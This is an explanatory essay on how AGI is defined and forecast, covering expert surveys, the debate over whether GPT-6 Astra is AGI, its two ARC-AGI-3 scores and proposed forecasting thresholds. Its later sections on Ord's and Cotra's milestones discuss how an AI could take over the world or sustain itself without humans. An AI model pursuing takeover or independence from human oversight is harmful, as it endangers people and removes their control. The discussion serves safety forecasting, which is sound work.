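The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey is especially useful for comparing driving with mathematics because the same panel forecast both. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters.

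The experts expected autonomous vehicles to make 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). To grow 74-fold, the share would have to double about once a year for six years. Waymo's rides in California grew by only 50% in the year to September 2026, although it also opened in many cities elsewhere. The forecast could still come true, but only if growth nationwide is much faster than it was in California.

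*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The survey closed on 15 September 2025, and AI solved Navier–Stokes about a year later.

Events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen, so this alone doesn't make the experts bad forecasters. But they disagreed widely about a question with fairly clear wording. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

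The panel didn't forecast AGI itself until the spring of 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Under this definition, the system can cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour.

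The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the two estimates gives only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the two published numbers are medians of separate answers.)

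The panel's AGI is easier than HLMI in most ways, since it doesn't require robots or have to be cheaper than people. Yet the panel gave a later date than the AI researchers gave for HLMI, despite answering two and a half years later. The difference can't come from a stricter standard of ability, but it may come from the requirements that the system be on sale and that most panellists agree, or from who was on the panel. Only 120 of the 277 experts who answered the mathematics question were computer scientists or worked in industry, and the rest were economists and think-tank researchers.

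Asking what a panel will agree on can also cause confusion. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop cures for cancer. A reader objected that the survey had instead asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of events. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25%.

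### How much of the disagreement is about words?

Many forecasts differ in more than their definitions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group of forecasters surveyed around the start of 2025 had a median of 2030 for HLMI, 17 years earlier than the AI researchers' 2047. The forecasters were a different and more AI-focused group, and their question defined HLMI as AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work.

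This mistake can appear in reviews too. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. They then apply the results of the 2023 survey to that definition, although the survey's respondents had answered a much more demanding question.

Asking the same population about FAOL instead of HLMI moved the median by 69 years. On the HLMI question alone, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than those who had studied elsewhere.

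Other surveys ask different groups the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with only 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

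A programmer and a nurse have different work in mind when they answer the second question, so the two groups' answers to it aren't quite comparable. The first question means the same thing to both groups, so most of the gap in their answers is probably a disagreement about facts. The staff may know more about what is coming, and may also be too confident in a technology they are building.

The largest gap of this kind comes from the 2023 discussion of automating remote work between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, who had all studied the question for years. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. They had already agreed on what would count as automating remote work, so a clearer definition would not have closed the gap.

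Sarma and colleagues trace such disagreements to three questions. The first is whether current methods can reach AGI with more computing power and data, or whether researchers need new ideas. The second is how quickly businesses will use AI once it exists. The third is how quickly AI will improve once it can do AI research.

The question about businesses is partly about what "AGI" means. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because one is forecasting an ability and the other its effects. The other two questions are factual, and people would still disagree about them if everyone used the same definition.

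It is hard to tell from a year or two of benchmark results whose expected date is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups predicted 2025's benchmark scores about equally well. They seem to disagree less about next year's scores than about how much a system with high scores will be able to do in the world.

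### Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Earlier this year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his forecast this autumn, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

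Patel argues that AI has advanced extremely quickly in areas where a computer can check the answer, and that much of AI research is like this. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. It would then make so much progress in a single year that it would soon match the best experts in everything else.

A reader who uses AI at work every day replied that they weren't seeing anything like this. Patel (2026) agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that a model like GPT-6 can't automate all office work, because it lacks basic abilities to learn on the job. His forecast assumes that AI research is more like mathematics than like driving, and that AI researchers will then be able to solve the problems that make driving and accounting hard. It therefore doesn't require current models to be close to replacing accountants.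 This year's results in mathematics give the first assumption some support. The second is much less certain, since a faster researcher may still have to wait for data from real roads and offices.

Two weeks later, Patel hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026).

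Patel's and Erdil's dates are ten years apart, but they are forecasting different things. Full automation presumably includes plumbing and nursing, which need many good robots. An AI could know more than any surgeon without being able to operate, and it isn't obvious whether such an AI would meet Patel's description. Someone could therefore expect superhuman experts in 2030 and full automation in 2040 without contradiction.

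Kokotajlo and Erdil gave probabilities for the same event, so their disagreement is easier to measure. Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an "intelligence explosion" before 2029, in which rapidly improving AI becomes more competent than any human expert. With the same scoring in bits as the bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, Kokotajlo would gain at least 1.3 bits if it happened (log2(0.5 / 0.2)), and Erdil would gain at least 0.7 bits if it didn't (log2(0.8 / 0.5)).

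Patel was surprised by how much Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil doesn't, but he expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. In 2023 Erdil put the automation of remote work about 40 years away. His median for full automation, a harder goal, is now only 14 years away. The change of definition should have made his date later, so he has clearly changed his mind about the facts.

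Kokotajlo also forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", a much narrower milestone than superintelligence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, mainly because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than he expected.

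### The dates side by side

The table lists the medians from earliest to latest. The panel's date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Patel expects the event by 2030, but he didn't describe that year as a median.

| Definition | Source | Date asked | Median | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a truck better than people | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | 2027 | Not met |
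| Metaculus' weaker AGI | Anthony | October 2025 | October 2027 | Not met: no general system has shown it can learn the video game as required |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | No company has reported it |
| Better than people at every cognitive task | AI Futures Project | Around the start of 2025 | 2030 | Not met |
| As good as the best experts in every field | Patel | November 2026 | By 2030 | Not met |
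| Metaculus' stronger AGI | Longterm Wiki | March 2026 | September 2032 | Not met |
| Full automation | Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | 2040 | Not met |
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2047 | Not met |
| Better than 90% of professionals at non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 2050 | Not met |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | About 2050 | Met by November 2025 |
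| Solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Todd | December 2024 | About 2054 | Met in September 2026 |
| FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2116 | Not met |

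## Has AGI already arrived?

AGI had still not arrived in December 2026 by the definitions in those forecasts, although two of the best-known people in the industry had announced three months earlier that it was here.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. When asked at the launch briefing whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered, "I think it might be about this model." He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

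Brockman was less definite in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. "In some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now," he said, but the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" could be Astra, the one before it or the next one. OpenAI had once expected a moment that everybody would recognise as AGI, but he said it "hasn't played out like that at all". At the briefing he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler took this as a sign that the term is now marketing.

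On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Earlier the same day OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution.

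Huang's post didn't define AGI, though in March he had accepted a test from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked when an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Fortune (2026), adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable forever. On an earnings call in August, he dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone, TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) reports. By September he had stopped mentioning the $1 billion company. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the technology analyst Gil Luria says such a company remains "a hypothetical" until an AI, or one person with an AI, builds it.

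Huang profits when people believe in AGI, which is a reason to check his claim but not a reason to think it false. The bigger problem is that his claim comes without a test, so nobody can check it.

### What the AGI Society compared

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", so it could only report how much evidence there was for each test.

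Most of the evidence came from work on a computer. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using ordinary software) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society relied on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed.

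The society also listed benchmarks for abilities outside text. It cited Waymo's comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers, and Open X-Embodiment, a project on robots that work in varied settings. But the evaluations of Astra that it summarised covered reasoning, browsing, programming, cybersecurity, science and professional work, not driving or robotics. Waymo's safety record can't count towards Astra's score because it is evidence about Waymo's cars.

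The society made a similar point about mathematics. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, but an internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Crediting "AI" with driving taxis, proving theorems and writing software combines the achievements of at least three systems.

### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

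Brockman emphasized Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. People can solve all the games. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says leading models had been scoring about 1%.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score comes from a different version of the harness, the software around the model. A model plays each game through a long series of separate requests. In the standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long.

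| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores were measured at different effort levels, maximum in one set-up and high in the other, but the gap is almost as large at the same effort. Memory also mattered far more than extra reasoning. With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard set-up. At maximum effort, the run with OpenAI's features cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

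Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether any AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. The question would resolve as "yes" or "no" for the same model, released on the same day, depending on a detail few forecasters would have thought to specify.

It isn't obvious which set-up is fairer. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare companies on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the roughly 500 members of the public in the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so OpenAI's features seem closer to the conditions they played under. The 99.9% score is the better guide to what Astra can do in practice, while 62.7% is the more relevant figure if an AGI should be able to manage with whatever notes it writes.

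Even the higher score would not satisfy ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was efficient in these games, needing fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels when it used OpenAI's features. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI.

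### The case that human-level AI exists

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), the best-known academic argument that AGI has arrived, came out seven months before Astra. It starts from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main steps of the argument and replies from several philosophers.

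Chen and colleagues point out that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and which problems they can solve, without looking inside their heads. No single test is conclusive, but evidence accumulates. They argue that current models have already provided more evidence than we ask of any individual person, and that demanding still more from a machine is a double standard.

People who argue that AGI has already arrived answer the usual objections with counterexamples. One objection is that language models don't set their own goals. They reply that the Oracle of Delphi would have been intelligent without doing so if it had really answered every question correctly. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Models also need far more examples than a child does, but proponents argue that slow learning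 doesn't reduce the ability eventually gained, just as a chess master who took ten years to learn the game can be as good as one who took a year.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the date earlier still, so on his view Astra is an improvement on earlier AGI. In a 2023 Noema article, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, he and Peter Norvig argued that language models had already achieved generality, even though they did some tasks badly. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer although it was slow and unreliable. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model which masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

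Several philosophers were unconvinced, including Tim Maudlin, who objected that an enormous table storing a reply to every possible message would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. It therefore matters how a system produces its answers, and knowing that an answer came from an unaided human is relevant evidence rather than bias. Maudlin is right that behaviour can't define intelligence. But nobody could have stored a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had found one, so this year's mathematics makes it much harder to dismiss AI's answers as retrieval.

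Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the argument about bodies. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then call it biased to include movement, which humans can do. They could fix this by limiting their definition to tasks that don't require a body, as many others have. Will Conner's objection is harder to answer. If general intelligence includes the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt to pursue them, an oracle lacks that ability, and the comparison with Delphi simply assumes that it isn't required.

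### The case against

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of "AGI". The term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. A benchmark measures a narrow skill in controlled conditions, and companies increasingly train their models on questions similar to those in the benchmarks. An AGI would therefore be expected to score highly, but so would a system that fails when conditions change slightly.

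They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs of people, and the pigeons could do this with pictures they had never seen, but that didn't show that they could reason about people. In a more recent experiment, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable. But where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident.

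Some of their arguments have become less convincing. They played down AI's mathematical results as quick recombinations of known methods, applied to problems that may have stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. That explanation doesn't fit Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians have worked on. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that gain depends on how employers use AI as well as on what it can do.

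The argument about reliability has held up much better. The best models still lose about ten points on Humanity's First Exam when they have to be right every time, and Astra matched professionals on only about 21% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Within hours of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) applied the same reasoning to it in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He accepted reports that it was a genuine advance and was pleased that it seemed to build explicit models of the games it played. He called the robustness of that ability "THE key question" and expected many failures on open-ended tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

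Other critics named different gaps. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a slightly odd argument against human-level AI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel does, but faster, would meet most people's definition.

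The economist Basil Halperin looks for signs of AGI in interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow, so faster expected growth should raise the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). Halperin's rule of thumb is that the real rate rises by one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates are not near 10%, as they would be if investors expected AI to produce growth of 10% a year. Roytburg reports that two MIT economists found that long-term government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases, which suggests that the releases disappointed investors.

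This is good evidence that investors don't expect an economic explosion, but much weaker evidence about Astra's abilities, because a model could match a well-educated adult at desk work and still take decades to transform the economy. Investors can also be wrong, as nearly everybody was about mathematics.

### Who moved the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived complain that critics raise the standard each time a machine meets it. The Turing test was the main benchmark for machine intelligence from 1950, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, but hardly anyone now accepts a convincing chatbot as proof. Chen and colleagues compare such critics to scientists whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success", and call their position "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

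Critics answer that a program's success on a test can show that the test was a bad one. In 2003 the computer scientists Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests but could do nothing else. Readers could sensibly conclude, without moving the goalposts, that an IQ test doesn't measure a program's intelligence.

One way to tell the two apart is to look at what the critic wrote before the result. ARC Prize passes this check because it said in advance that a top score would not prove AGI. Another way is to see what else the system can do. If it fails at things that are easy for people who pass the test, as the IQ program did, the test was a poor proxy. If it does well at those too, the critic needs a better reason for rejecting the result.

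A critic also has to give some credit for each test a system passes. In the earlier example, passing four unrelated exams raised the chance that a system was an AGI from 10% to 90%. A critic who accepted those figures beforehand and still puts the chance at 10% after the system passes all four has moved the goalposts. A critic who said from the start that lesser systems would pass just as often as AGIs has not moved them, but should not have proposed the tests.

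Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus by name of raising his standard for AGI. Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which asks for the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, several of which hardly any human could do. The dates don't support the accusation, since Marcus and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024 and *A Definition of AGI* came out the following October. Marcus did choose the harder of his two standards, but no score for Astra on the easier one has been published, so he hasn't rejected a result he had promised to accept.

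Forrester published its criteria for AGI in August 2025, and by those criteria it declares that AGI is here but "barely competent". Astra built its own tools during the games, learned within a single session and could collaborate to a limited extent. Forrester deserves credit for publishing the criteria early, but they were loose, and it judged the result itself. Its definition of AGI requires software that acts autonomously across domains. But the first of its four stages, which it says Astra has reached, requires only effective work in one domain under close supervision, and many people would call software like that a good tool rather than AGI.

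As this example suggests, people can also lower the standard for AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse AI's promoters of weakening the definition until existing products meet it. Huang's changes of standard between March and September are harder to defend than anything Marcus did, because Huang ended with no standard.

### Driving towards the Bay Area

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the approach of AGI to driving towards the San Francisco Bay Area. People disagree about which outlying towns belong to the region, but this doesn't matter to a driver leaving Chicago, who only needs to head west. It starts to matter when the driver gets close.

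The argument has become so heated because whether Astra is an AGI depends on which definition one picks. Nobody needed a precise definition to see that Deep Blue wasn't one. This difference suggests that the dispute is a sign of progress.

The comparison with arriving in the Bay Area fits AI imperfectly. A car is in one place at a time, but an AI with uneven abilities can be well past the threshold in mathematics and far short of it in driving. The edges of the Bay Area are also only an hour or two apart by road. If the different thresholds for AGI are decades apart, a forecaster has to say which one they mean long before anyone reaches it.

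### Verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

The table applies the main definitions only to Astra, because that is the system Brockman and Huang were talking about. "Untested" means that no known result shows whether Astra meets the definition, even if other systems have failed.

| Definition | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Nano AGI": beat chance on a multiple-choice test | Met | Much weaker models did so years ago |
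| Agüera y Arcas: attempt an open-ended range of tasks in language | Met | Language models did so by 2023, in his view |
| Forrester's first stage | Met | Only just, and by Forrester's own marking |
| IMO gold | Very likely met | OpenAI's 2025 model won gold, and Astra scores 97.6% on harder problems |
| IMO Grand Challenge | Not met | OpenAI has not released Astra as open source |
| "Truck AGI": drive anywhere a person can | Untested | No known attempt, and no other AI can do it |
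| Metaculus's weaker question | Untested | No known attempt at the video game under the rules |
| Metaculus's stronger question | Untested | No known two-hour Turing test or model car |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Untested | Marcus knew of no AI that had done even one |
| Chen and colleagues: almost all human cognitive tasks | Untested | They think earlier models qualified, but there is no agreed list of tasks |
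| Competent AGI, on Google DeepMind's grid | Untested | Nobody has built the full benchmark |
| 100% on *A Definition of AGI* | Untested | No published score; GPT-5 got 57% |
| A $1 billion company | Untested | No AI is known to have built one |
| ARC Prize: learn any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not met | 62.7% in the set-up that ARC Prize thinks an AGI should solve |
| 99% of remote jobs | Not met | Matched professionals on about 21% of Remote Labor Index projects |
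| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Not met | The same result, and most jobs can't be done entirely from home |
| Better than 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation | Not met | The same result |
| Nilsson's employment test | Not met | Includes manual jobs as well |
| HLMI and FAOL | Not met | Require every task or occupation, at lower cost than people |
| Automated coder | Not met | No company has said it would rather lose all its engineers than its AI |
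| Transformative AI | Not met | No sign of economic growth near 20% a year |

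## Which definition should a forecast use?

GPT-6 Astra meets some definitions of AGI and fails others, so anyone who wants to put a date on AGI has to choose between them. A good forecasting threshold would have five qualities:

- It tracks the ability the forecaster cares about.
- Two strangers who read it would agree on whether an AI had met it.
- An AI with only narrow skills can't meet it.
- It comes early enough for people to do something about it.
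- Somebody would decide something differently because of it.

None of the definitions so far has all five properties. Olympiad gold was fairly easy to check and came early, but a program that could only do mathematics might have won it, and governments had little reason to change their plans because of it. No narrow system could reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and nearly everyone would have to change their plans if machines could do that. But HLMI would be useless as a warning, because many of the effects people want to prepare for would probably come first.

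These conflicts are hard to avoid. For strangers to agree on whether an AI has passed a test, the test has to specify details, such as which exam the AI sits or which video game it plays. Each detail gives developers something to train for, or adds an obstacle that has little to do with intelligence. A broader test has less of this problem, but AI will pass it later and people will argue more about the result.

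### A milestone people can bet on

Some forecasters accept the narrowness and predict a single, clearly defined milestone. Forecasters can't build a track record on AGI until people agree that it has arrived, but they can build one on nearer events. Sarma and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. Scoring the forecasts identified people and methods that did much better than the rest. In a smaller exercise on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

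However, a milestone people can bet on may not be what they want to know about. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs, and hundreds of experts helped build it. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that building complex benchmarks is a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do our jobs.

Sarma and colleagues suspect that precise criteria make the dates on forecasting sites too early, because a narrower goal is easier to achieve. Such criteria can also make the dates too late, as with the video game requirement in Metaculus's weaker AGI question.

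### The consequences themselves

The philosopher Toby Ord prefers to forecast the consequences directly, even if nobody can define them precisely. His threshold is AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Plans that would produce results after that point are likely to be badly disrupted, so its date is a deadline for work such as making AI safe.

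Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can't say exactly when they enter it, but they are still right to rope themselves together beforehand.

A reader objected that Ord's examples of dramatic change, which also included AI making half of all people permanently unemployable, were no clearer than "AGI". People could argue for years about whether an AI could take over, or whether someone was permanently unemployable or just unemployed. Ord agreed that the examples were vague and might happen at different times, but saw no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. A forecaster who predicts when AI could do 99% of remote jobs still has to work out how that date relates to the deadline. They can also get held up by the last 1%, which might include jobs that people keep for legal reasons.

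Ord is right about the last 1%, but the comparison to a cloud captures only one kind of vagueness, a blurred edge. Ord's examples may also be several different thresholds. For instance, AI might double the pace of research while most people still have jobs. A forecaster who defines AGI by its consequences can still pick one of them.

### An AI population that needs no people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a dramatic and more concrete milestone. A "completely self-sufficient AI population" is a set of AI systems, along with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair buildings, mine quartz, make chips from it, and eventually find new sources of energy and materials.

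Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, so self-sufficiency is closely connected to the risk of extinction. She also thinks people interpret phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" in very different ways. In January, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast crazy.

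The milestone depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. If humans still maintain the power stations, the AI isn't self-sufficient, even if it could learn to do the work. Cotra is happy with this, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate such work within a couple of years of being able to do so.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra's and Lee's forecasts are decades apart. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, gave the milestone less than a 10% chance within 20 years and put the median 50 years away. Six years earlier, he had written that delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, and they still aren't. Lee thinks robots lack anything like the human hand, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would cost too much to repair. Chip factories also rely on know-how that nobody has written down. Cotra replied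 that robots are probably limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that a capable enough AI could learn the missing know-how by trial and error.

No one will test self-sufficiency directly, because that would mean removing all the humans. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether AI still needs the few people doing the rest. She also concedes that self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and that AI could take over the world while it still depended on people for physical work.

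Cotra therefore suggests weaker milestones, such as an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee thought the AIs would need tens of millions of people, but agreed that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything. Cotra expects one or more of these milestones to be more useful for policy.

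### How long a task can AI do?

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. A system is a "*t*-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts given time *t* per task. The system itself has no time limit. A one-minute AGI might answer questions about a short article better than most experts could in a minute, while a one-month AGI would also have to beat them at month-long research projects.

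A scale lets forecasters check progress along the way. Ngo's rough guess was that AI had reached one second in 2023 and that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half. A working day is very roughly 10,000 seconds, or four tenfold increases from one second, so AI would reach that after about six years, in 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo expected growth to speed up, with *t* at 2,000 seconds (about half an hour) in 2026 and no limit from 2027.

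METR's 17.4-hour horizon for Claude Mythos Preview far exceeds both guesses for this year, but it covers only software tasks, at 50% reliability. Nobody seems to have measured *t* across most cognitive tasks.

A reader who had helped to design a new kind of lidar objected that tasks that take people the same amount of time can be very different. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, and so might developing the ideas needed to understand an unfamiliar machine. The reader expected language models to be able to summarise the book fairly soon, but never to develop the ideas. Ngo replied that AI wouldn't master all month-long tasks at once, but would master them closer together in time than people might otherwise expect.

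Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have an even chance of completing software tasks that would take a person years or decades, if the results are cheap and easy to check. It gives slightly less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A forecaster who predicts a "one-month AGI" should therefore specify which kinds of month-long tasks it could do, including whether their results must be easy to check.

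### Several dates instead of one

Sarma and colleagues recommend matching the threshold to the decision. Security policy should respond to what AI can do in a laboratory, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Policy on jobs can follow what happens in the economy. In 2024 war games, participants' recommendations varied greatly with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had.

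Separate dates also suit an AI that is very good at some things and poor at others. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubts AGI will be the next big breakthrough, because AI's abilities are so uneven. He also thinks AI may already have dangerous capabilities. Leading AI companies partly work this way already, since their safety frameworks call for extra protection when a model gains a specific dangerous ability, even if the model isn't considered AGI.

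A list is weak because people can easily ignore each item on it. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating milestones as trip wires for an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single result changed policy much. Sarma and colleagues count an AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own as one signal for reconsidering long timelines. Recent models can already finish about a week's work, so governments may soon have to decide whether to act on that signal.

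A long list also lets a forecaster point to whichever prediction came true. The forecaster can prevent this by writing down in advance how much each milestone would change their mind, as Christiano did before the Olympiad bet.

### No AGI date at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AGI as a target. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast it with the first atomic bomb, which had undeniably worked and changed the world almost immediately. In their view, an announcement of AGI would be open to doubt and have no such immediate effect, so it would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

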